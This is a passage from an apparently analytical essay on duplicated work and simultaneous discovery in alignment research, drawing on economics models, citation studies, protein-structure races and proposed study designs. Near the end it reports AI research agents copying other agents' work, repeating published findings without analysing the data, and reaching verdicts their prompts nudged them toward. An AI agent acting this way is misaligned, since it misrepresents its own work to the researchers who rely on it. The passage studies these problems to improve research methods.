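Under these assumptions, half of $q$ is always more than $q-p$, so the second condition is easier to meet. The two amounts differ because part of a newcomer's expected reward comes out of the other researcher's share.

Time makes the bias stronger. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with $z_H=3$, $z_L=1$, $p=3/8$ and $q=1/2$. With only one period, putting both researchers on the valuable problem is as good as splitting them. With a second period in which they can work on whatever remains unsolved, splitting them at first is slightly better, raising the total expected value from 2.50 to about 2.55. But neither researcher wants to move to the less valuable problem, because that would lower their own expected reward from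 1.25 to about 0.90. The valuable problem would still be there in the second period, but a researcher who leaves it can't count on being the one who solves it.

The same pattern holds with many researchers and problems. Competition sends too many people to the areas with the highest expected return and too few to the rest. The crowded areas needn't contain the most important problems, because an easy problem can also offer a high return. In a rough calculation where researchers didn't move between problems, the best allocation was worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses can be much larger when researchers do move. Patents don't help, because they give rights to solutions but not to open questions.

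Researchers can also waste time on an approach that someone else already knows to be hopeless. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that start on a risky project and can switch to a safer, less valuable one. Successes are public but failures are not. A firm that reaches a dead end switches without telling its rival, to avoid competition on the safer project. The rival then keeps working on the risky project, which cannot succeed.

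Silence can also lead a firm to abandon a good project, because a firm that hears nothing from its rival starts to suspect that the rival has hit a dead end. Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with numbers chosen to resemble drug development. The risky project has about a 17% chance of being sound. If neither firm announces anything and the weaker firm finds nothing itself, its estimate of that chance falls to about 6% after three years, and it gives up.

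In this example, the firms spend an average of 14.9 years of work on each successful risky drug, but would need 11 if they shared what they knew. Together, the two problems reduce the value the firms could have produced by 12% to 13%, nearly all of it because of repeated dead ends. The loss is 12% even when a success on the safer project brings a net return of only one dollar, since that dollar is enough to make a firm hide its failure. These figures depend on the numbers chosen for the example and aren't measurements of the industry. Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to report dead ends.

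### How well the models fit alignment research

Successful alignment results become public at least as quickly as these models assume. A team can post a result within days, and rivals can stop or change direction as soon as they see it. This limits duplication after the first publication but not in the months before it, when the two inoculation-prompting teams did most of their overlapping work.

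Alignment teams post unfinished work and disappointing results, so their dead ends are less hidden than those in Akcigit and Liu's model. A negative result can even earn credit, as the conference paper by Kantamneni's team did. Smaller failures often stay private for a while, probably more because writing them up takes effort than because teams want to mislead rivals. Nabeshima, for example, mentioned one unsuccessful variant of the Matryoshka method only after Bussmann's team had listed it as an open question. The loss from undisclosed dead ends is probably below the 12% in the drug example, but nobody has estimated it.

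A team that is narrowly beaten can still get credit. Later papers cite both Matryoshka posts, and the inoculation-prompting teams arranged to share priority. This reduces what a team loses by finishing second, but it could also increase crowding. If both teams in the example of the popular approach got full credit when both succeeded, the second team would expect 0.40 from the popular approach and 0.20 from the other, so it would have even less reason to switch. Giving both teams full credit also weakens Kitcher's argument, because his researchers avoid crowded methods only if a crowd reduces their share.

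The models' least suitable assumption for alignment research is that a second success has no value. Dasgupta and Maskin exclude independent confirmation in a footnote, as "a different matter altogether". Such checks are important in alignment, where most of the seven additional projects either tested a finding in a new setting or found something wrong with an earlier one. Counting their value makes parallel work look better than it does in the models, but mainly when the teams have different sources of error.

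The models also assume that researchers know how promising each problem or method is. In 2023 nobody knew how useful sparse autoencoders would be, and their value is still disputed. If many teams overestimate the same method, crowding wastes more effort than Hopenhayn and Squintani's calculation suggests. But one of those teams may also find out what is wrong with the method.

Shared funders could act somewhat like the planner in these models. A funder that supports two teams can see their plans before they publish and ask one to try a different approach. Alignment has relatively few large funders, which makes this easier than in most sciences. But this works only if the teams share a funder, and the two Matryoshka posts list no funder in common. A dominant funder can also make teams more alike by favouring the same methods and advisers, which would raise $c$ even if no two of its grants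 paid for the same experiment.

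## What has been measured in other sciences

Nobody has measured how often an alignment team has a rival close behind, or how much a team speeds up when it fears one. Researchers have estimated both in other sciences, but most only counted simultaneous discoveries, and those counts are weak evidence of time saved. Structural biology offers better evidence because a public database records when each team had its result.

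### Lists of multiples and the Poisson model

Merton's evidence included a list of 264 multiples from 1600 to 1950. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later compiled a list of 1,434, going back to 1350. Li and colleagues call it the largest so far and report that it took him a decade of manual searching.

Neither list can show what share of discoveries are multiples, because both leave out singletons. They also leave out failed attempts. Merton pointed out that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem without solving it. He thought this mattered for funding, because agencies in several countries were trying to avoid "wasteful duplication". He accepted that duplication could be wasteful on routine problems, but warned that a hard problem might go unsolved if a funder gave only one or two grants for it on the assumption that several teams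 would succeed.

The Poisson model is one way to estimate what the lists leave out. Suppose many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery in a given period, and that $\mu$ of them succeed on average. The probability that exactly $k$ of them succeed is

$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}.$$

With an average of one discoverer, researchers miss 37% of possible discoveries, make 37% once and make 26% more than once. Other averages give different results:

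| Average number of discoverers | Missed | Made once | Made more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every discovery | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 for every discovery | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 0.2 for half of them, 1.8 for the other half | 49% | 23% | 28% |

If the model is roughly right, a field can make a quarter of its possible discoveries more than once and still miss more than a third. Frequent multiples therefore don't show that discoveries are inevitable. The model also quantifies Merton's warning. Doubling the average from one to two more than doubles the share of multiples but cuts the share of missed discoveries from 37% to 14%. Someone who looked only at published papers would see the extra duplication but not which discoveries would otherwise have been missed.

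Nobody can count missed discoveries, so the estimate of their share comes entirely from the model. Computer simulations have added complications to the model, such as researchers who tell each other about their successes and failures. These versions produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of missed discoveries.

### Why some discoveries have many discoverers

The Poisson model also predicts that very large multiples are extremely rare. With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, only about one in 100,000 would have eight or more. Li and colleagues compared this prediction with four datasets: Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 multiples from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they found through citations. All four had a long tail, meaning that discoveries with many discoverers were much more common than the model predicts.

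One possible reason is that some questions attract far more teams than others. In the last row of the table, half of the questions are popular and half are neglected. The overall average is still one discoverer, but discoveries with five or more discoverers are about five times as common as in the first row. Common triggers could have a similar effect. Whitty mentions three independent proofs, all from around 2003, of the same property of an algebraic structure called a Moufang loop. All three depended on a 70-page classification theorem from 1987, so finding such a proof was probably very unlikely before that year and much more likely afterwards.

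Li and colleagues acknowledge that the long tail contradicts the Poisson model, but still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable because historical context produces them, not isolated genius. The first explanation for the long tail, crowding, would weaken that conclusion, because some questions would get many answers while others got none. In the uneven example, researchers miss 49% of possible discoveries, compared with 37% when they spread their effort evenly.

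### Finding multiples through citations

To find multiples without reading millions of papers, Li and colleagues used a measure of how far a paper displaces the work it cites. Let $N_i$ be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only its references. The measure is

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}.$$

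If 100 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with its references, and 80 cite only the references, $D$ is (100 − 20)/200, or 0.4. A high value suggests that later researchers stopped needing the older work. Li and colleagues argue that $D$ mostly reflects competition with the new paper's most-cited reference, because that reference typically receives about 40% of all citations to the reference list.

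They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a $D$ above 0.2, then grouped them by most-cited reference to find multiples. To support this grouping, they showed that a displacing paper and its most-cited reference belonged to the same field 62% of the time, compared with an expected 1.5% for random pairs.

This is weak evidence that the papers are equivalent. Researchers mostly cite work in their own field, so random pairs are a weak baseline. There were also only 292 fields, and a field as broad as molecular biology contains thousands of separate questions.

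A shared reference also doesn't make two papers independent. A main example is the structure of DNA, where Watson and Crick replaced an incorrect model by Pauling and Corey, which Franklin and Gosling also rejected. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray results before they finished their own model, so this pair fails the fifth of the six checks.

The measure can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) explains that simultaneous discoverers often cite each other, and later papers then cite both. This makes each paper look as though it still depends on its references. In 1964 Peter Higgs published his account of how particles get mass at about the same time as François Englert and Robert Brout, and he cited their paper. His paper has a $D$ of −0.27, but without that one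 citation it would have had 0.28. A search for papers above 0.2 would therefore miss it.

The same could happen in alignment, where Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders cites the work of Cunningham's team. Important papers can also score low for other reasons. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, has a $D$ of only 0.03. Li and colleagues also left conference papers out of their main dataset, and those make up much of the formal literature on machine learning.

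### Papers that later researchers use in the same way

Kim and colleagues trained a model on paths through the citation network to give each paper two positions in a high-dimensional space, one based on the work it draws on and the other on the work that draws on it. If two papers' second positions are close together, later researchers use the papers in similar contexts. A single citation between the two makes little difference, because the positions depend on the whole network.

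Kim and colleagues searched 332,518 physics papers for pairs that were each other's closest neighbours and had come out in the same year, and found 18,417. After removing review articles, they checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, 30 reported results that the same authors had spread over several papers, and 16 were neither.

Nearly half of the apparent multiples were therefore one group's work published in parts. An automatic search of the alignment literature could also wrongly count *Recontextualization* and Wichers's paper on inoculation prompting as independent discoveries, although they share authors.

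The 34 cases also don't show how common multiples are in physics, because Kim and colleagues selected papers that were similar, highly cited and published in the same year. They counted papers as independent if the authors acknowledged the other work in the text or in a citation. An acknowledgement shows that the authors knew of the other work by the time they published, but it doesn't rule out earlier contact.

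In 2020, Michaël Bikard used citations to find what he called idea twins, papers with similar content that came out at about the same time and that later authors often cite together. He proposed them as a research tool because comparing what happens to two teams' papers on the same finding can separate the effects of the finding from those of the team or its institution. But Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, note that his method misses pairs in which one paper gets nearly all the citations, as well as every project that a team abandoned after a rival published.

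### Races to solve the same protein

Hill and Stein avoided both problems by studying structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication, a step called the deposit. The database records the date of the deposit but keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the database releases the structure after a year, so the data also include unpublished projects.

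Two teams count as racing if they worked on the same or a very similar protein and the losing team deposited its structure before the winning team's became public. The losing team must therefore have had its result before it could see the winner's. This is close to the fifth check, and researchers can apply it to thousands of projects using deposit dates.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 structures, or just under 5%. Lists of multiples can't provide this kind of figure, but the database can because it also contains structures that nobody else was about to publish. The 5% figure probably underestimates all overlapping work, because it excludes teams that gave up before depositing and races in which the structures became public less than two weeks apart.

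The proteins that teams raced to solve were more important on average. Papers on them received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other structures. A count that starts from well-known results will therefore show a higher rate of multiples than one that covers the whole field.

Two teams that finish close together may have spent very different amounts of time on the work. In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, studied the same pair of joined proteins. Leiden collected its data in February 2012 and deposited its structure on 3 April 2013, 14 months later. Irvine collected its data in September 2012 and deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, after little more than six months. Irvine's structure became public on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August, nine weeks later.

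Without Irvine, readers would have waited those nine weeks. In most races in the data, the runner-up delay was less than six months, because the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's came out, and structures usually become public within six months of deposit. This limit follows from how Hill and Stein defined a race, so it doesn't show that gaps are short in general.

### What losing a race costs

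Losing projects did moderately worse than winning ones. They were 2.6% less likely to lead to a published paper and nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, which left them with 44% of the pair's total. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers were published. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4%.

The winners were somewhat more likely than the losers to come from North America or from a top-50 university, and Hill and Stein adjusted for these and many other differences. The losing structures were about as good as the winning ones on two standard measures of quality.

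Reputation affected how much credit the winner received. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the pair's citations, compared with 46% for an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one.

Losing also had some effect on careers. Five years later, scientists on losing teams were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures. Their later work received 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer if they had been new to the field.

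Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists what they expected from such races. The respondents estimated a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication, but the rate in the data was about 3%. They expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations, almost three times the actual penalty. Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and those most worried about being scooped may have been more likely to answer.

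An older survey makes the worry about being scooped look less exaggerated. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom reported that nearly two-thirds of scientists had been scooped at least once in their careers, and that a third were moderately or very concerned about it happening to their current work. These results can fit a risk as low as 3% per project, because a scientist who completes 30 projects, each with that risk independently, has about a 60% chance of being scooped at least once. Hagstrom covered other fields and an earlier period, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how a small risk per project can affect most scientists over a career.

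Teams scooped before depositing had more time to react, and they took 1.4 years longer to get from data collection to deposit than teams scooped afterward. They tended to add more structures, write more about what the protein does and build on the winner's result. Because of this extra work, the gap between winner and runner-up can greatly overstate the runner-up delay, as may have happened with the last criticism of contrast-consistent search.

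### How competition changes speed and quality

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the same database to study how competition affects the work itself. Proteins that promised more important results attracted more competition than less promising ones, and teams finished them faster but produced lower-quality structures. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, teams on the most competitive proteins deposited their structures two months sooner than teams on less sought-after ones.

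Hill and Stein also considered whether the quality was lower because promising proteins are harder to study. They looked separately at scientists whose jobs made them care less about publication and priority, and found that the link between a protein's promise and the speed and quality of the work was weaker for this group. Difficulty alone would not easily explain this difference, which supports the idea that competition made teams rush.

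The data in *Scooped!* seem to fit this picture. The best-known measure of quality is resolution, the finest detail that the X-ray data can show, and smaller numbers are better. It averaged 2.32 ångströms for winners, 2.33 for losers and 2.24 for structures outside the races, so racing teams did slightly worse than other teams whether they won or lost. But the averages alone can't show whether haste or difficulty explains the gap, since a new protein may be harder to solve than another version of a known one.

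Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between \$1.5 billion and \$8.8 billion since the database began in 1971. Getting an answer two months sooner can therefore leave later researchers with more work, though they may still prefer it if a rough structure is good enough for their purposes.

### Which findings carry over to alignment

The lists of multiple discoveries apply least well to alignment research. They span centuries in which news travelled slowly, and they can't show how much later a discovery would have come without one of its discoverers. The citation methods are more modern, but they need years of citations, and most alignment results are too recent. For alignment, both kinds of evidence support only the modest conclusion that multiple discoveries are normal and aren't by themselves a reason to suspect copying.

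The 5% figure from structural biology doesn't carry over to alignment research. It depends on how long finished work stays hidden, because two projects count as a race only if a rival makes its deposit during that time. Finished work in structural biology stays hidden for months, while an alignment team can post a result within days. If rivals finish at random times, hiding results for one week instead of four months would produce about a seventeenth as many races. Overlap during the earlier months of work could be just as common, but no alignment database would show it.

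It is also harder to tell when two alignment teams are working on the same thing. Hill and Stein contrast proteins with research on the minimum wage, where two papers can address the same question with methods so different that the first doesn't scoop the second. The Matryoshka posts resemble a protein race, but the criticisms of contrast-consistent search are more like the minimum-wage papers.

Losing a race to publish probably hurts researchers less in alignment than in structural biology. Most of the citation penalty in structural biology came from journals that preferred the first paper, whereas alignment researchers often read and cite a result before any journal or conference has judged it. Hill and Stein mention that losers might also get little credit because they usually can't prove they would have succeeded without the first team. Bussmann could prove it, because his comment under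 Nabeshima's post described results he already had. But alignment researchers also apply for jobs and submit papers to selective conferences, and nobody has measured how much they lose there by coming second.

The finding that competition makes teams faster is more likely to apply. It requires only that researchers want to be first and can choose when to stop working, and both are true in alignment. Structural biologists usually take one to two years from data collection to deposit, so two months is 8% to 17% of that time. The same proportion of a nine-month alignment project would be about three to six and a half weeks, which could be more than the ten days at the low end of the estimate of the time a second team saved in 2023. This calculation is only a rough guide, because Hill and Stein compared more and less competitive proteins, not one team with two, and the 2023 teams showed little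 sign of racing.

Competition probably lowers the quality of alignment research too, though the size of the effect could be quite different. Alignment researchers can repair a hasty result with little effort, as the Matryoshka researchers did in their joint paper. But structural biologists have standard measures that reveal a poor structure, and alignment researchers have nothing comparable for a poor experiment. The favourable probing results of late 2024 looked sound until someone tried stronger baselines. If competition makes alignment teams careless, other researchers may take longer to notice than they would in structural biology.

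## What evidence could settle the question

The teams involved in simultaneous discoveries know much of what outsiders have to guess, such as when they started, when they had their result and which projects they dropped. Collecting this information would take mostly expert time, and \$150 an hour is a reasonable price for that. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced researchers this rate in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The hours in the cost estimates here are guesses.

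### Start dates

It is unclear whether a second team saved ten days or two months in 2023, mainly because nobody knows how much working times vary between teams on the same question. Finishing dates can hide large differences in working time, as they did for the protein teams at Leiden and Irvine.

The most convenient record of when an alignment project started is the first commit in its code repository. This isn't always reliable, because teams read and plan before they code, and they may publish a cleaned copy without the history. Grant applications and the project plans that participants write for mentorship programmes go back further. A few teams also leave public records, such as the early post that *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* mentions.

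A feasible dataset would start with 300 randomly chosen alignment results published between 2023 and 2025. For each, the researchers would look for another team's result on the same question within 18 months before or after it, then apply the six checks. If 5% to 10% had a match, there would be 15 to 30 pairs. Each team would report when it first wrote down a plan, wrote code, had a version of the main result, learned of the other team, and made the work public. Teams that didn't want to publish their documents could show them to a neutral person.

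Sampling results at random removes the bias toward close finishes that people happened to notice. Dating each project by when it reached its main result, rather than by its publication date, also avoids distortion from coordinated releases and hurried write-ups. The sample would still miss teams that never published.

If $W_i$ and $W_i'$ are the working times of the two teams in pair $i$, the spread $s$ in working times comes from

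$$s^2 = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(W_i - W_i'\right)^2.$$

If working times follow a bell curve, the error in $s$ is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$ of its value, or 18% with 15 pairs and 13% with 30. Either sample is enough to distinguish a spread of 17 days from one of 60, the values used in the low and middle estimates for 2023. Because projects differ in length, in practice the researchers would express each difference as a share of the pair's average working time.

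A small spread would favour the view that second teams mostly duplicate work, while a spread of several months would mean that having a second team often produces the answer sooner, even if the published gaps are short. With an hour to screen each result and ten hours to investigate each pair, the study would take about 600 hours and cost \$90,000.

### Abandoned work

A survey could find teams that produced no paper. Hill and Stein used a protein database that recorded such teams, but alignment has no similar record. The survey should cover former participants in mentorship programmes as well as current researchers, since people who left the field may have dropped more projects.

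The wording matters because people remember being scooped better than they remember ordinary projects. The questions should therefore start with all projects and ask about rivals only afterwards:

1. "In 2024 and 2025, how many research projects did you spend at least two weeks on? Include any you did not finish."
2. "In how many of these did you learn, before publishing, that another team had substantially the same result?"
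3. "Think of the most recent case. When did you start, and when did you learn of the other team's result?"
4. "What did you have by then: a plan, early results, the main result or a draft?"
5. "What did you do next: publish as planned, publish sooner, extend the project, join the other team or stop?"
6. "If you had never heard of the other result, what are the earliest and latest dates on which you would probably have published?"
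7. "Did your work contradict the published result, or cover anything it left out?"

The fourth and sixth answers matter most. If scooped teams typically had a draft and were two weeks from publishing, the field lost nearly a whole project each time, and the winner brought the answer forward by only two weeks. If they typically had early results and needed another six months, less work was lost, and the winner brought the answer forward by six months. Answers to the last question would show whether the field also lost corrections, as it may have with the unpublished Othello results.

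If 300 people each reported four projects, the survey would cover 1,200 projects. If rivals published first on 5% of them, it would find 60 cases, or fewer after removing duplicate reports from colleagues who worked on the same project. Paying each person for 20 minutes would cost \$15,000, and 100 hours of design and analysis would cost another \$15,000. The sixth question is the weakest because few people know when they would have finished a project they gave up.

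### Team departures

When a large group leaves a topic, researchers can check whether later results slow down. They could test this with the move away from sparse autoencoders that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced at Google DeepMind in March 2025. If other teams then answered the open questions as quickly as before, DeepMind's work had probably been replaceable. If progress slowed, the team had been helping the field get answers sooner.

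It would be better to record when each question on a list written before the departure got an answer than to count papers. If there were, say, 30 papers a quarter, even a 40% drop from one quarter to the next would be hard to distinguish from chance. The January 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* contains such questions, and those on other methods could serve as a comparison group.

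But the effect of this departure is hard to isolate. Other researchers were reading the same evidence that had persuaded DeepMind's team. The announcement itself could also have persuaded people to leave, an effect separate from the loss of one team's labour. The break was also incomplete, since Gemma Scope stayed available and Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote the probing paper that Kantamneni and colleagues presented that summer. Finally, papers from the following months came partly from projects already under way.

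Negative results continued to appear. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in artificial data, although they explained about 71% of the variation. Nobody can tell whether DeepMind's team would have found this sooner if it had kept working on sparse autoencoders.

Departures for unrelated reasons, such as a closed office or a lost grant, would be more informative, but a study would need many of them. Analysing the DeepMind case would take about 150 hours and cost about \$22,500, and even a clear slowdown would have more than one explanation.

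### The same question for several isolated teams

The most direct test is to give several teams the same question, keep them apart and record when each reaches a conclusion. This avoids most of the distortions in published dates, because the teams start on the same day, can't react to each other and are counted even if they fail.

Suppose four teams answer a question after 10, 14, 20 and 40 days. One team chosen at random would take 21 days on average. The faster of two random teams would take 13 days on average, the fastest of three 11, and the fastest of all four 10. The second team therefore saves eight days, the third two and the fourth one. If this pattern held across many questions, two teams would usually be worth having for speed, but four would not.

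The closest human precedents are social scientists' many-analysts studies. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes one in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In another, described in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. A third study, in which 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about market quality, involved 343 researchers and about 27 years of work.

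These studies compared verdicts, so they help little with timing, but they show why an experiment on timing should record verdicts too. If the fastest team in the referee study had been one of the nine, most of the other teams would have rejected the first answer. The experiment should therefore also measure the time to the first verdict that later work confirms.

For alignment, a modest version would use five questions that one person can answer in about four weeks, such as whether a new kind of probe beats a simple one on a given task. Four researchers would work separately on each question, which would take 3,200 hours in total and cost \$480,000, plus computing. The organisers could also tell half the researchers that someone else is working on the same question, to see whether rivalry makes them faster. But with ten people in each group and working times that vary by 20%, the error in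 the comparison would be about nine percentage points, so a speed-up of 8% to 17%, the range from structural biology, would be hard to detect.

### Parallel experiments with AI agents

AI agents make such experiments much cheaper. Gao and Xiao repeated the design of the finance study with 150 agents, using different market data. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost \$1,558. Like the human teams, the agents disagreed, mostly because they differed on a few defensible choices. On a question about trading volume, 95% of the variation came from whether agents measured it in shares or dollars.

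The trial runs also show why isolation matters. Before the researchers separated the agents, some found and copied others' work. In the main experiment, written reviews from other agents hardly changed the spread of results. Showing every agent the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread sharply, but largely because the agents imitated those reports. Agreement after contact was therefore weak evidence that the agreed answer was right.

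Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets, including the football data. Even among the 3,303 analyses that passed an automated check, agents with the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite verdicts. Agents urged to search hard for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told the hypothesis was implausible.

Two experiments from Anthropic, both partly done in its fellowship programme, used AI agents to work on alignment problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score runs from 0, no better than the weak model, to 1, as good as training the strong model on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours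 at a cost of about \$18,000.

Chen and colleagues published their results in August 2026, with a blog version called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Each team of five agents tried to train one of ten faults, such as sycophancy or deception, out of a small model. For seven of the faults, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas and the humans couldn't.

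### How often the agents had the same idea

Chen and colleagues found that agents working on the same fault usually settled on one training method. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so two proposals drawn at random would both use that method about 96% of the time. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

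The agents could read each other's results on a shared forum, so these figures don't measure the rate of independent discovery. "Preference optimisation" is also a broad category, and two methods within it could easily fail the check for a matching new step.

The team also measured how quickly different starting points converge. On jailbreaks, they sorted the agents' proposals into eight families and calculated the entropy

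$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of recent proposals in family $i$. A value of $H$ bits means as much variety as $2^H$ equally popular families. Agents that started from five different human ideas began at 1.9 bits, or 3.7 families, and agents that shared one human idea began at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, both kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

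Different starting points had a more lasting effect in the other experiment, by Wen and colleagues. Agents without assigned directions soon crowded into a few approaches, while agents with different directions stayed spread out. But Wen's agents got only one-line directions, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes as deliberately vague. Chen and colleagues gave their agents complete proposals, which the agents could abandon after a fair trial. The two experiments also used different problems, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

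One case comes closer to a multiple between people and machines. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Their refinements differed, but both drew on earlier work on consistency training, so they had a common trigger.

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment without the forum, on sycophancy. The agents' best method closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with the forum, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference. Sorting the methods from the run without the forum would be more useful, because it would show how often agents choose the same method when they can't see each other's results. Sorting the 30 human ideas in the same way would provide a human figure for comparison.

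### How far agents can stand in for human teams

Results from agents can probably set limits on the human figures but not replace them. Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower range of methods than the human teams had, and that different models tended to choose different measures. Estimates from a group of agents built on one model are therefore likely to be too high for how often human teams would have the same idea. They may also be too low for how much a second team helps, since teams that work alike tend to get stuck in the same places.

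Human and agent analysts sometimes give similar totals even though their answers are distributed differently. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares them on the football question, where 76% of human reports and 86% of agent reports concluded that there was bias. The agents' reports clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the humans' were spread more evenly.

Using different agents doesn't guarantee independence either. In *ResearchClawBench* (2026), agents try to rediscover published scientific results. Across 40 tasks, the median correlation between pairs of agent systems' scores was 0.77. If their errors were correlated that strongly, eight systems would count as only 1.25 independent teams. That estimate is too low, because some of the correlation comes from tasks that would be hard for anyone.

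Agents may also know the answer already. In pilot runs, some of Bertran's agents repeated published findings about the referees without analysing the data. Agents may also all be wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this danger for research whose results people can't easily check. An experiment that treated an answer as correct because the agents agreed on it would miss such errors.

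Given these problems, agents may be better suited to a narrower test of whether a common trigger makes the next step obvious. The organisers could take a model whose training data ended before a known multiple discovery, give it the paper that prompted the discovery and block internet access. For the Matryoshka case, they would supply the paper on feature absorption and count how many isolated agents propose nested dictionaries. If most did, the idea was probably obvious to human teams too. If hardly any did, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that old might be too weak to find the idea.

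Running ten isolated agents on each of ten questions for 48 hours would cost about \$106,000 at the \$22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid. The agents' hours wouldn't translate into human working times, because agents don't divide their weeks between projects, wait for a mentor or worry about being scooped.

### Registered completion dates

Teams could also record their expected finish dates before they learn of any rival. At the start of a project, each team would send a neutral registrar a short description and the dates by which it thinks it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of publishing. It would update the dates every month, and the registrar would keep the records sealed until the project ended.

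When another team publishes first, the last forecast the scooped team made beforehand gives an estimate of the runner-up delay. The news hasn't affected that estimate, so it can be used whether the team then hurries, extends its work or gives up. The register would also record start dates and abandoned projects as they happen, so nobody would have to remember them later.

Teams would probably be too optimistic, but the registrar could correct for that using projects that nobody scooped. If those projects usually took one and a half times as long as forecast, a team that expected to publish in eight weeks would probably have needed twelve. Repeated forecasts of a few weeks would suggest duplicated work, while forecasts of several months would mean the first team had produced the answer sooner.

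The registrar will sometimes see that two teams are doing the same work, and not telling them could waste months of their time. One solution is for teams to agree beforehand that the registrar will tell randomly chosen pairs at once and the rest after two months. This would also measure how much time early contact saves, which could only be guessed for Nabeshima and Bussmann.

If teams spent ten minutes a month on the register for each of 100 projects, they would spend 200 hours a year. Another 100 hours of administration would bring the cost to \$45,000 a year. If only 5% of projects were scooped, the register would yield about five useful cases a year, so it would have to run for at least three years, and far longer to test the effect of early contact.

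### Which designs to pay for first

Ranked by how much they would reveal for the money, the designs come out like this:

| Rank | Design | Rough cost | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start dates for a random sample | \$90,000 | Six months | Misses unpublished projects |
| 2 | Survey of abandoned work | \$30,000 | Three months | Relies on memory and guesses |
| 3 | Registered completion dates | \$45,000 a year | Three years or more | Few cases each year |
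| 4 | Isolated AI agents | \$106,000 | A few weeks | Agents think too much alike |
| 5 | Isolated human teams | \$480,000 plus computing | Six months | Only five short questions |
| 6 | DeepMind's departure | \$22,500 | Two months | Too many other explanations |

Collecting start dates is the first priority because it would provide the missing data on how much working times vary, and dated documents are more reliable than memories. The survey is cheaper and covers the teams that the documents miss, so the two should be done together. Anyone who can wait for results should start the register now, since nobody can add honest forecasts afterwards. An experiment with isolated human teams would give the cleanest answer, but the same money would pay for the start dates, the survey and more than seven years of the register.

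None of these designs can measure the queue delay, the time a question would have waited in a much smaller field, because they only time teams on questions somebody has already chosen. If half as many researchers had worked in the field since 2022, some questions might never have occurred to anyone. The designs also cannot cover singletons, which have no second team to time.
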